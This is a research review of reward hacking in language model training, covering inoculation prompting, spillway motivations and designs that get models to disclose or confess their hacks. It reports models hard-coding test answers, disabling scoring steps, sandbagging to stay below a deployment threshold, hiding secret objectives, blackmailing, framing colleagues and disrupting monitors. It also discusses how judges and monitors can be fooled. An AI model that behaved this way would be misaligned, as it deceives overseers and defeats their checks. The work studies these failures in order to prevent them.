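Two groups working separately published the idea in October 2025. Both tested it in supervised finetuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers and no grader scores the model's own attempts.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) gave the simplest demonstration in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learns both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the model later answered other questions in English, though often still in capitals. When the prompt was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish, in ordinary lower case.

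They also used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to counter emergent misalignment. When training included this prompt, models finetuned on insecure code, reward hacks or eccentric tastes in art and music gave far fewer misaligned answers to unrelated questions. But the models kept the narrow behaviour they had trained on, even without the prompt. A prompt about malice seems to prevent malice but not the hack itself, so a developer who wants to prevent both needs a prompt that also covers the hack.

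Wichers and colleagues asked whether a model could learn a useful skill from flawed examples without the flaw. They tried four settings:

| Model | Flaw in the training examples | What the inoculation prompt told the model | Result compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B | Code hard-codes the answer to the one visible test | Write code that works only on that test | More correct solutions, fewer hacks |
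| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Restaurant reviews that mention ambiance always get high scores | Reviews in the ambiance category score higher | The best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Gemma 2B Instruct | The user's answer to a maths problem is always right | Behave as if the user's answer is correct | Less agreement with wrong answers, slightly worse maths |
| Qwen 2 7B | Replies in online debates are abusive | Write a very mean reply | Less abuse, slightly more persuasive replies |

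Every training example in the coding setting was a hack, but with two of the four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems than it had before training, probably because hard-coded answers still teach correct syntax and how to follow instructions. Unrelated instructions, such as a request not to use C#, worked much worse. When the examples were clean, inoculation did not significantly damage the skills being taught. This matters because a developer who can't tell which environments are flawed has to use the prompt in all of them.

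The method was sensitive to wording. In the maths setting, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made the prompt much less effective. Longer training also seemed to weaken the protection in two settings. Two of the six models became more willing to follow requests for the unwanted behaviour.

### Why asking for a hack might prevent it

One explanation is that permission changes the meaning of the hack. If a user asks for working code and the model cheats, rewarding the cheat also rewards disobedience. If the prompt invited the cheat, the model followed instructions, so the update doesn't favour a more deceitful character. Tan and colleagues suggest a related explanation for their "malicious" prompt, in which a model infers bad intent from the training examples and the prompt already accounts for that intent.

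Permission can't be the whole explanation, because inoculation also works for answering in Spanish, which isn't disobedient. Africa and Holmes describe a variant that replaces the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that brings out the unwanted trait but contains no words that could be read as permission.

Both of the original groups lean toward a different explanation, that the prompt already produces the behaviour and so leaves less for training to teach. Wichers and colleagues put this into a simple model. Let B be how often the model hacks under the inoculation prompt before training, and R the rate to which the reward eventually pushes it. Then

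change in hacking in ordinary use = k × (R − B)

where k is the share of the change that carries over once the prompt is gone. Suppose the model ordinarily hacks 5 percent of the time, R is 90 percent and k is 0.8:

| Hacking under the prompt before training | Change under the prompt | Change in ordinary use | Hacking in ordinary use after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +85 points | +68 points | 73% |
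| 50% | +40 points | +32 points | 37% |
| 90% | none | none | 5% |
| 95% | −5 points | −4 points | 1% |

On this account, the best prompt is the one that makes the model hack most before training, which a developer can check without a training run. In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues tested, prompts that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour protected better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. The exception was Qwen 2, which did not hack under any of the prompts before training but still benefited from them.

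A prompt that also brings out skills the developer wants to teach can keep the model from learning them, so a good prompt should bring out only the hack. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both playful and brief, with a prompt asking for brevity, and it learned to be playful without becoming brief. When they tried to teach empathy while inoculating against playfulness, the model learned neither, presumably because playful answers also tend to be warm.

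Tan and colleagues found more direct evidence that the prompt works by bringing out the behaviour. After they taught a small Qwen model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish, the prompt "You are Bob" protected against learning to speak Spanish about as well as a prompt that mentioned Spanish. A similar prompt about Alice, who writes in capitals, had a weaker effect.

A worse possibility is that the model learns the hack in full but ties it to the prompt, which then works like a password (k is close to zero in the formula). If so, a string of random characters would protect as well as a request to hack, and removing the prompt would remove useful skills along with the hack. Tan and colleagues found that a meaningless string did not protect against emergent misalignment. In Wichers and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4.1 mini, k was consistently close to 1.

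But in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke found across seven setups that some of the apparent protection comes from training with one fixed prompt and testing with another. Arbitrary prompts could also keep traits from spreading, including traits the developer wanted. Rephrasing the inoculation prompt from example to example restored the wanted traits, but also some of the unwanted ones.

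Africa and Holmes show that a model trained with inoculation can still learn a good deal of hacking that ordinary tests don't reveal. After they trained Qwen3.6-27B on hard-coded solutions, it hard-coded its answers to 96.3 percent of new problems. With a version of inoculation that mixes in clean examples, the figure fell to 4.9 percent. When they put the inoculation prompt or a close variant back, it rose to 75.6 percent, compared with 31.5 percent for the original model under the same prompts.

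Their remedy is to inoculate with a new token that no user can type, then delete that token before release. This lowered the rate under the English prompts to 29.7 percent, close to the original model's rate. They conclude that the method hides the behaviour rather than deleting it. The method also failed on sycophancy and harassment.

The experiments are easiest to explain if inoculation both reduces what the model learns and makes some of what it still learns depend on the inoculation prompt, with the balance varying by setup. The second effect is a concern even if no user types that prompt, because *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that inoculated models also misbehaved under some harmless prompts.

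### Does the prompt have to name the hack?

Khalifa and colleagues tested inoculation in reinforcement learning. During training, they told the model that it could override the function that checked its answer to always return true. Both of their models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, hacked in nearly 100 percent of attempts with this text and hardly at all without it.

The method did less well at teaching the model to solve the puzzle. In the Qwen2.5 model, the rate of truly correct answers fell early in training and recovered only partly, perhaps because a model that almost always cheats produces few genuine solutions to reinforce. Lowering the reward for detected hacks let the rate recover and keep improving. Removing the hacks from the earlier training examples worked best, with about 78 percent of answers correct. Forbidding the model to touch the tests worked worst, and the stricter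 of two warnings reduced correct answers to zero.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to inoculation, which is meant for hacks that are harder to detect. Every hack in Countdown-Code changes a file, so a program can catch them all by comparing the files before and after. But inoculation also had an advantage in this experiment, because the prompt described the exact hack, which developers can't do for hacks they don't know about.

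Alex Mallen, who co-wrote the paper with Wichers, has argued that a general prompt may be enough in reinforcement learning. In supervised finetuning, the example answers come from elsewhere, and the prompt may not account for everything wrong with them. If an example contains an insult and the prompt is only an instruction to hack the tests, the model isn't inoculated against insulting people. In on-policy training, the model learns from outputs it has just produced. If an otherwise well-behaved model hacks when given the prompt, it probably does so because of the prompt. Rewarding the hack should then strengthen the link between the prompt and hacking, and the model should stop hacking when the prompt is removed. Mallen offers this as a reason Anthropic found general prompts effective in reinforcement learning, while Wichers and colleagues needed specific ones.

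A later experiment suggests that a specific prompt still helps. *Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* describes training Llama 3.3 70B with GRPO on coding problems, each with one wrong test. The model could see the tests, so it could pass by hard-coding the answers. After training with the best general prompt, which asked for hacks without describing any, the model still hacked about 50 percent of the time when the prompt was removed. That rate was about 0 percent after training with a prompt that told it to hard-code the answers. The general prompt's result was also unstable. At one learning rate, hacking without the prompt fell to zero in one of two runs, and the researchers don't know why.

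Mallen's argument explains why a general prompt might help at all, but this result fits Wichers and colleagues' formula better. The specific prompt made the model hack much more often before training began, so it had less to learn from training. However, a developer who can describe a hack this precisely can usually also write a classifier to detect and penalise it. Inoculation would still be useful if the developer didn't want to train against the classifier, or if the attempts contained good work alongside the hack.

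### Other ways to change the lesson

Ordinary inoculation uses the same prompt for the model's attempts and for the update. In recontextualization, which Azarbal and colleagues proposed in 2025, the model makes its attempts under a prompt that discourages cheating, and the developer swaps in a prompt that permits it before calculating the update. The model therefore tries fewer hacks, which addresses one of inoculation's drawbacks, and it is still trained on the remaining hacks under the inoculation prompt. Wichers and colleagues cite evidence that this can reduce reward hacking.

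Mallen's argument counts against the swap. A hack that appeared under a discouraging prompt did not come from the inoculation prompt, so the update is less likely to tie the hack to that prompt. The gradient depends only on the text and the new prompt, but Mallen argues that the original prompt can still matter because the two prompts may lead to different hacks. For example, the permissive prompt might make an early exit likely, while the model hard-codes its answers under the discouraging one. Strengthening the permissive prompt's influence would then be a poor way to make hard-coding more likely, so the update may make it more common whatever the prompt. A model that hacks after a warning may also have written out its reasons for ignoring the warning, and the update reinforces those too.

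In evaluation-conditioned training, each prompt describes how good the model's grader is. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) trains a model with accurate descriptions of several flawed graders. When the model is later used, its prompt describes a better grader than any in training. Unlike inoculation, which tries to cut the link between the flawed reward and ordinary behaviour, this method keeps the link and relies on the model to work out what a better grader would reward.

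In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained to judge a user's answers to one-digit additions, with a description of the grader. Each grader had a suggestibility score between 0.5 and 1.5, which was also the reward for agreeing with a wrong answer. Correctly rejecting a wrong answer always earned 1, so whether flattery or honesty earned more reward depended on the grader. When then given a grader with a suggestibility of zero, the model accepted 21.6 percent of wrong answers, compared with 47.9 percent after training without descriptions. However, three of the nine training runs failed, leaving the model as sycophantic as it had been at the start.

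In the other experiment, Harris and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on politically slanted articles labeled with their slant. When asked for unbiased writing, the model then gave even-handed answers 64.8 percent of the time, compared with 49.8 percent after training without labels. The original model did so 82 percent of the time, so the labels prevented less than half of the drop. Neither experiment involved a model cheating on code, and the team didn't compare its method with inoculation.

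A developer can also leave the hacked attempts unchanged and add training that encourages better behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of this approach on Claude Sonnet 4, using scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague. Training it on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also showed careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well.

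The researchers also trained models on documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have and on stories about admirable AIs, which in one test cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Behaviour in the test scenarios also improved faster when the researchers varied the chat tasks by adding tools, which the tasks didn't require, and more complex system prompts.

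One of their variants reverses inoculation by putting a prompt urging ruthlessness in front of well-behaved answers, so that training had to change the model's behaviour more. They report that this produced a larger reduction in misbehaviour.

The reinforcement learning environments in these tests rewarded harmless behaviour, so the tests don't show whether the effect would survive training that rewards cheating. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to hack in environments that encourage it. Anthropic later found that alignment environments can substantially reduce reward hacking, which is more encouraging, but that finding may concern a different kind of training.

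### Spillway design

If an inoculation prompt fails, it does little to determine what the model becomes. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes preparing for that failure by giving the model, before reinforcement learning, a fairly harmless motivation to score well on the current task. This motivation is named after the channel that carries excess water safely past a dam. When the model later earns reward for a hack, the training update should strengthen this motivation and leave more dangerous ones unchanged.

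Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, points to several signs that inoculation needs to be paired with another safeguard. In Anthropic's production experiments, inoculated models still hacked after training and became somewhat misaligned. Inoculated models also hacked after training on a separate benchmark. The prompt may also lose its influence over a long training run, because it is always the same and a model can do just as well by ignoring it and hacking regardless.

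The proposed motive needs several properties to be safe:

| Property | What the model should want or believe | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Satiable | The maximum score is enough, and more is no better | The developer can satisfy the wish at no cost |
| Credulous | What the developer says about scoring is true | A promise of full marks works |
| Stable | Its motives shouldn't change without the developer's approval | Reflection or an attacker doesn't turn it into something else |
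| Limited to the task | Only the current score matters | Copies of the model have less reason to collude |
| Closed to outsiders | Only scores the developer approves count | Nobody else can buy its cooperation |

In training, a model that can't pass the tests might reason that it should exit early because it wants the top score and an early exit will earn it. In use, the developer tells the model that it will get the top score whatever it does. Exiting early then gains it nothing, so it can try to fix the program and admit failure if it can't.

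This builds on an earlier Redwood essay, *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, which argues that an AI with no need to chase reward could focus on problems whose solutions people can't easily check. For this to work, the model must have some good motives left once its wish for a high score is satisfied, and it must trust the developers' promise about rewards. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that models able to learn during deployment would probably notice if developers lied about rewards, and would stop believing them.

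The proposal comes with a long list of drawbacks:

- Making score-seeking prominent could cause the model to hack earlier and more often in training. That could slow its learning and create reflexive hacks, which it performs out of habit and which no promise of full marks would stop.
- A model that considers score-seeking acceptable may resist hacking less, even in use.
- The new motive could weaken inoculation, because some of the updates that would have tied hacks to the prompt would strengthen the motive.
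- The model may come to associate its skills with the pursuit of a score, and stop trying hard once it has been promised one.
- A single, coherent wish could make the model a better schemer than one with a collection of bad habits.
- Explaining all this to the model tells it a lot about its own training, which could help it resist being changed.

The first experiments used the Llama 3.3 setup described above. The researchers trained the model on synthetic documents about PRISM-4, a fictional assistant with a spillway motivation, then on 200 examples in which PRISM-4 was not promised a full score and decided to hack. During reinforcement learning, they told the model that its wish was unsatisfied. When they later told it that the wish was satisfied, it hacked about 10 percent of the time. Models trained with the best general inoculation prompt hacked 50 percent of the time, but they had no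 comparable preparation.

A model trained on the documents without the 200 examples still hacked about 100 percent of the time in use, which fits Jose and Stastny's finding that synthetic documents did not inoculate their models. But the examples demonstrated hard-coding, the same hack that training then rewarded, and a developer facing unknown hacks couldn't supply such examples. The examples also raised the model's hack rate to about 40 percent before reinforcement learning began, while the rate with the wish satisfied was about 0. Some of the protection may therefore have come from leaving the model less to learn from training, as a specific inoculation prompt does.

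The model hadn't quite acquired the intended motive either. When its wish was unsatisfied, it hacked even on simple problems with correct tests, where an honest solution would have earned full marks. Every training problem had a wrong test, so the run taught the model nothing useful, and the researchers point out that not training it at all would have been better in this setup.

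## The case for getting the model to disclose its hacks

A model can often identify its own cheating, so a developer may be able to find out about it by asking. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). Instead, o3 wrote a program that looked up and returned the correct answer, which the scoring code had already computed, and disabled a step that the scoring code needed to measure the running time. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this approach adhered to the user's intention, it answered no every time.

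That hack was easy to recognise because o3 described it in a note in its own code. According to METR, recognising other hacks can take familiarity with the task and a careful reading of the code, and asking the model could save some of that work. This is the main argument for disclosure, meaning the model's own report that it hacked or that a task can be hacked. The model has already found the flaw, so its report may be the easiest way to detect the hack.

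Ordinary training rewards a model for exploiting a flaw in its environment but not for reporting it. If honest reports are also rewarded, the model no longer has to choose between exploiting the flaw and reporting it. The developer also gets a description of the flaw, which inoculation prompting doesn't provide.

Knowing that a plan is a hack doesn't stop a model from carrying it out. In another task, METR told o3 to solve the problem as intended, or not to cheat, and o3 still planned a hack in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs even when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. This result is compatible with the case for disclosure, which relies on the model's knowledge rather than its restraint.

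### Four designs

Developers can ask for disclosure at different points, and the designs differ in what they reward:

| Design | When the model discloses | What training rewards | What happens to the hack's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting the task | Instead of an attempt, or alongside one | A report that judges accept, with more than the reward for a pass | A hack still earns it unless a check catches it |
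| Confession | After the answer, on request | The honesty of the confession alone | Unchanged |
| Mention in the reasoning | While working on the task | Imitation of examples that mention the hack, before reinforcement learning begins | Unchanged |
| Questioning | After the attempt | Nothing, or imitation of honest answers | Unchanged |

Only the first design gives the model a better option than hacking. In the other three, the model still hacks and is still rewarded for it, so disclosure reduces hacking only if the developer uses the disclosures to fix the environment.

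### Reporting a task as hackable

Some models will flag a problematic task instead of cheating when given the option, even without training to do so. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) let agents submit a short string that flagged the task for human attention and ended the run. On the software-repository tasks with contradictory tests, this option cut cheating from 54 to 9 percent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 percent for o3. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller.

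The original prompt already told the agents to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, but the run then continued and kept returning failures. Ending the run early also leaves fewer chances to cheat, but that probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since allowing repeated submissions had raised the average cheating rate only from 33 to 38 percent.

Roger Dearnaley's *Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable*, a post from no later than March 2026, proposes adding this option to reinforcement learning. The model could call a tool to report that a test is flawed and explain how. If the judges accept the report, the model receives a higher score than it would for passing the test, for example 110 percent of full marks.

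The model must support each report with a description of the hack and two submissions that differ by only a few lines and both obviously fail to do the task. Only the submission that uses the hack passes. For the station-platform task, both programs could return zero for every timetable, and one could start with the line that exits early. A judge doesn't have to solve the platform problem to see that this line made a useless program pass.

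A committee of large language models with different prompts checks the report, and a human security expert confirms its decision as soon as possible. The judges could also question a copy of the model about its claim. If the demonstration fails, a second model, trained to be a skilled and eager hacker, gets the report and the test and tries to make the exploit work. If it succeeds, the judges check whether it used the hole described in the report or found another one.

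Without checks, a model could collect the bonus by calling every task hackable. Dearnaley would therefore include a few environments that developers are confident are secure. A model that reports a hack in one of these comes under suspicion and can receive a large penalty or lose the reporting tool for a while. For an occasional mistake, the model gets no update and must retry the task without the option to report it. The judges keep the rejected report, and the model receives a severe penalty if it then uses the hack it described.

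A few other environments contain a flaw known to the developers. Reporting it earns the usual bonus, while passing the task triggers an investigation into whether the model exploited it. A commenter asked how developers could punish a hack they discovered after the update. One reply suggested returning to the previous checkpoint, correcting the score and continuing training from there, because hacking tends to spread quickly once it starts.

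When a report is confirmed, the developer fixes or withdraws the environment, checks others for the same flaw, and has judges look through earlier passes for the hack. The developer may have to return training to an earlier checkpoint if the judges find many cases, or if the human expert finds that the model tricked the judges into accepting a false report.

Nobody had tested the proposal when Dearnaley posted it. He expects it to damage a model's character less than inoculation prompting does, but acknowledges that it is much more complicated and trains the model to look for holes. Less honest users might later exploit that skill.

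### When a report pays

Suppose a pass earns 1, an accepted report earns 1.1, and the model makes an honest attempt after a rejected report. If judges accept a report with probability a, and an honest attempt passes with probability s, then

expected reward for reporting = 1.1a + (1 − a)s

In the hypothetical cases below, an honest attempt passes 10 percent of the time, and a hack on the flawed task passes 90 percent.

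| Task | How judges treat reports | Honest attempt | Hack | Report | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | Accept 90% of true reports | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | Report |
| Flawed | Accept 60% of true reports | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Hack |
| Flawed | Accept 60%, and pay 2 for each | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.24 | Report |
| Sound | Accept 5% of false reports | 0.10 | 0 | 0.15 | False report |
| Sound | Accept 5%, and deduct 0.1 for each rejection | 0.10 | 0 | 0.06 | Honest attempt |

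With a 10 percent bonus, reporting the flawed task earns more reward than hacking it only if judges accept more than 80 percent of true reports. A larger bonus lowers that threshold but increases the incentive to make false reports. On the sound task, a second try without penalty makes a false report worth the risk, so repeated false reports need to be penalized.

The update also depends on what the rest of the group does. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, one reports the flaw, one hacks, and six fail honestly. The report's advantage is +1.84 and the hack's is +1.62, so training still strongly encourages the hack. If seven attempts report the flaw and one hacks, the hack's advantage is −2.65. A small bonus therefore discourages hacking only once reporting is common. Until then, reports are useful mainly because they prompt the developer to withdraw the environment, ideally before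 the update.

A similar proposal from the summer of 2026, *rlvr that rewards red teaming the training environment*, moves the report to after grading. The model sees its score first, so it doesn't have to guess whether its hack worked. If the score is higher than the work deserves, the model can replace its submission with a bug report. A valid report earns more reward than the submission would have, and an invalid one brings a penalty. This version was also untested.

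The comments on that post discuss how to check the reports efficiently. If people verify each one, a single report can hold up training while many other attempts run in parallel. If a model verifies them, training may teach the reporting model to fool the verifier. One commenter suggests giving the reported instructions to a weaker model and seeing whether its scores rise sharply on a random sample of tasks. Another would start with breaches that ordinary software can confirm, such as access to a file that should have been off limits.

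### Confessions

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI trains models to confess. After the model answers, a system message asks it to list the objectives a good answer should have met and assess whether its answer met each one. The confession also lists uncertainties, conflicts and judgement calls. Another model scores the confession. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that hacked can admit it without losing reward. Barak and colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in.

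The argument for confessions is that honesty is easier than lying, even if the confession judge can be fooled. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a coding problem and a 50 percent chance of hacking the grader, so hacking has the higher expected reward. Lying in the confession might also work half the time. But a model that hacked the tests can show how it did so, and if the judge can verify that more than half the time, confessing has a higher expected reward than lying.

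To test this, Barak and colleagues trained a model with the same weak judge for both answers and confessions. Users asked for text with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write the requested number after each sentence, such as "(12)", whatever the real count was. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of the wrong answers, while the model's confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of them. The experiment didn't include a run with the same hack but without confession training, so it doesn't show how much that training contributed.

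Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training, on tests unlike the training tasks. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was much more likely to say that this had made it fail an objective. Before training, it more often discussed the behaviour but said it wasn't sure whether it had occurred. When the model hadn't misbehaved, training changed little. This looks more like an increase in thoroughness than in honesty, but either would help a developer find flawed environments.

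In one test, by contrast, fewer confessions counted as full admissions after training. The model was told that a score above 50 percent would prevent its deployment, and it sometimes answered badly on purpose. Most of the confessions that fell short were borderline cases in which the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit.

The incentive argument is weaker for subtle hacks. Suppose a judge would notice a well-hidden hack in only one of every 200 confessions that omit it, but would misunderstand one in 20 honest explanations of it. A model would then get full marks 99.5 percent of the time by staying silent and 95 percent of the time by being honest, so training would favour silence. A 10 percent bonus for confessing something serious would reverse this, provided the judge could recognise it as serious. However, Anthropic has already seen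 a model game a reward meant to encourage honesty.

The judge in confession training doesn't need to know the correct answers, so OpenAI can add the training to any production environment. It also worked on models that wrote no chain of thought. However, on several tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, a monitor did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought. Because confessions follow a fixed format, a model may also answer every question honestly without mentioning a problem the developer didn't think to ask about.

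### Teaching disclosure by example

The other two designs can use supervised finetuning on examples of disclosure. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) did this before reinforcement learning in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice questions with cues pointing to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When the model followed a cue without mentioning it, they had another model edit the reasoning to acknowledge the cue's influence, then trained Llama on the edited version.

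Next came reinforcement learning on a flawed grader. For 90 percent of the questions, the grader rewarded the wrong answer that the cue pointed to. The examples of disclosure had covered two kinds of cue, and the main test used five others. Turpin and colleagues measured the share of all responses that were undetected hacks:

undetected hacks = (1 − share of hacks the model mentions) × share of responses that are hacks

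| Training before reinforcement learning | Hacks mentioned before it | Hacks mentioned after it | Undetected hacks after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Ignoring the cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Mentioning the cues | 43% | 94% | 6% |

All three models ended up following the cues almost every time. Training the model beforehand to ignore the cues stopped working once the grader rewarded following them, and it left the model less likely to mention what it was doing. Training it to mention the cues didn't conflict with the reward, since the model could admit to a hack and still be rewarded for it.

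The benefit was smaller for cues that neither stage of training had covered. On those cues, 15 percent of the model's responses were undetected hacks with the extra training, compared with 63 percent without it.

Before reinforcement learning, the trained model correctly stayed silent about 97 percent of new cues that hadn't affected its answer. By the end of reinforcement learning, it mentioned the cues almost every time, whether or not they had affected its answer. This was close to the right policy in an environment where nearly every answer was a hack, and Turpin and colleagues suspect it wouldn't happen with a more realistic mix. The admissions also became less informative. At first the model often named the answer it would otherwise have given, but later it tended to say only that there was a hint.

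These hacks were simple enough to carry out without reasoning. A harder hack may need planning, and a model trained to discuss hacks in its reasoning might find some it would otherwise miss. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't seem to produce clear disclosure by itself. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) compares models trained to hack with models that hack because an automated search found a prompt that raised their reward. Those prompts often described the hack in detail. The trained models mentioned it less consistently in their reasoning, and usually only in passing.

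Questioning the model after the attempt can fail because the model can lie. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried to reduce lying by training GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about high-school facts. In half of them, the model gave a wrong answer and said no when asked whether it was true, and in the other half it gave a correct answer and confirmed it.

They then gave the model long tasks with a secret second objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights despite the higher cost, and told it to keep the objective confidential. The untrained model always denied having a secret objective, while the trained model nearly always admitted it. The trained model falsely admitted to a secret objective in 0 to 1 percent of cases without one. Its F1 score, which combines the share of objectives detected with the share of admissions that were true, was 0.98 out of 1.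 Follow-up questions recovered 28 to 100 percent of the details, depending on the task.

Which mistakes the model learned to admit mattered a great deal. When Li and colleagues trained it only on the admissions, with the wrong answers already filled in, it no longer revealed any details of its secret objectives. On difficult questions where the model consistently believed a wrong answer, training it to give the correct verdict on its answers removed most of the benefit, while training it to give the verdict it believed restored much of the benefit. By analogy, training a model to confess to hacks it considers legitimate may teach it to repeat an accusation without making it more honest.

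The training also made the model less likely to follow a system instruction that conflicted with a user's request, with compliance falling from 72 to 61 percent. The model still pursued its secret objectives as successfully as before. It could read those objectives in its prompt, whereas a hack learned in training may be a habit it can't describe. *Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior* (2026) takes a more direct approach and trains GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 agents to call a reporting tool when they behave deceptively.

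### What the model doesn't know

All four designs depend on the model recognising its hack, which it sometimes fails to do. On some of METR's tasks, o3 reliably said that its hacks matched what users wanted. METR suggests that models may see certain tasks as games where finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge. Barak and colleagues found that confessions failed more often when the model was confused than when it had misbehaved intentionally. In the sorting example from Beigi and colleagues, the model seemed to believe at step 40 that its fake object was a solution, so a confession at that point might have reported success. By step 140, the model could have described the problem.

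A sincere excuse is harder to correct than a lie, because rewarding honesty doesn't change what the model believes. Inoculation prompts could make such excuses more common, since they tell the model that the hack is allowed.

Defenders reply that the developer needs only enough reports to find each flawed environment. If a model admits one hack in ten, and 50 attempts in an environment contain a hack, the chance of at least one admission is 99.5 percent. The developer can then repair the environment and search the other attempts for the same hack. The model only has to mention what it did, such as writing a program that exits before the tests run, and doesn't have to explain its motive.

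That calculation assumes each hack has the same independent chance of being disclosed. If the model discloses every instance of one hack but classifies every instance of another as legitimate, more attempts won't reveal the second. It may help to ask what the program does instead of whether it cheats, since a model that classifies an early exit as legitimate can still report that its program exits early. Similarly, the list of uncertainties in OpenAI's confessions lets a model report a doubtful choice without calling it a failure.

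False reports add up over repeated attempts too. If a model wrongly reports a hack in 1 percent of attempts, a sound environment has about a 40 percent chance of at least one false report in 50 attempts. With hundreds of sound environments, reviewers would get many false alarms and might start to dismiss real reports. Dearnaley's paired submissions would help, because the developer can run both programs and discard any report whose hack doesn't work before a person reads it.

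## Does learning to hack make a model misaligned more broadly?

Whichever approach a developer chooses, the model will earn reward for some hacks. How much this matters depends on what else those hacks teach. If a model rewarded for exiting early learns only to exit early, the main harm is that it programs less well, and the developer can reasonably fix the most damaging environments and tolerate the rest. But if the same training also makes the model willing to sabotage a monitoring system, any remaining hack is a safety problem, even in an environment that hardly affects the model's skills.

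A model could also learn to seek reward, which people often confuse with reward hacking (Meinke, 2026, *Alex Meinke's Shortform*). The boat that circled the lagoon hacked its reward without any concept of reward. A model can also seek reward without hacking. For example, it may notice that it could hard-code answers to the tests, guess that another grader would catch it, and do the work properly. Its good behaviour then depends on its expecting a competent grader.

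These lessons should lead to different behaviour after training:

| What the model learned | A new task with a flawed grader | A chance to do harm, with nothing to score | Learning that graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular tricks | Cheats if a familiar trick fits | No change | No change |
| Reward seeking | Looks for whatever will score | Depends on whether it imagines a grader | Becomes more honest |
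| A malicious character | Cheats when that suits its aims | Sometimes does the harm | Honest only as a cover |

A model can learn a mixture of these, and most experiments test for only one or two of them.

### The UK reproduction

Golechha and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's finding holds for models that anyone can download, since outsiders can't inspect Claude or its training environments. They trained two sizes of Olmo 3, whose developer publishes the whole training process, and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. A model could hack their coding environments by exiting early, returning an object that compares as equal to everything, or adding a file that changes the test report to a pass.

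The models learned about these hacks in one of two ways. In some runs, the prompt described the hacks and asked the model not to use them. In others, the prompt didn't mention them, but the researchers had already trained the model on about 70,000 generated articles, papers and blog posts about the hacks. This method, called synthetic document finetuning, implants a belief by training on text that treats it as true. When the prompt described the hacks, all four models learned to hack under most of the settings tried. With the documents alone, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. A configuration mistake also produced runs with both the documents and the prompt descriptions, and these runs showed the most egregious behaviour.

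Golechha and colleagues then gave the models tests unrelated to coding and combined the results into one score. These are some of the most affected runs:

| Model and source of the hacks | Combined score | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor | Questions about alignment | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, documents and prompt | 14.8% | 71% | 3% | 10.5% | 4.4% |
| Olmo 7B, documents | 12.8% | 65% | 4% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
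| Olmo 32B, prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 7% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Olmo 32B, documents | 5.7% | 15% | 15% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 4.1% | 4% | 18% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

The combined score is lower than the average of the four tests because it is their sum divided by six, apparently because two tests that the researchers dropped still count as zeros. The highest-scoring run averages 22 percent across the four tests, but only 6 percent without the framing test. That single scenario therefore accounts for most of the misalignment in the worst runs.

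As a baseline, the researchers ran the same reinforcement learning with the hacks disabled. Olmo 32B with the documents was significantly more misaligned than this baseline. The result for Olmo 7B was less clear, because its baseline had also drifted toward misalignment. GPT-OSS 120B's score hardly changed with the prompt alone but fell significantly with both the documents and the prompt.

Golechha and colleagues report that the documents alone raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any reinforcement learning, an effect that Anthropic did not see in its own models. Hacking therefore accounts for only part of the final scores.

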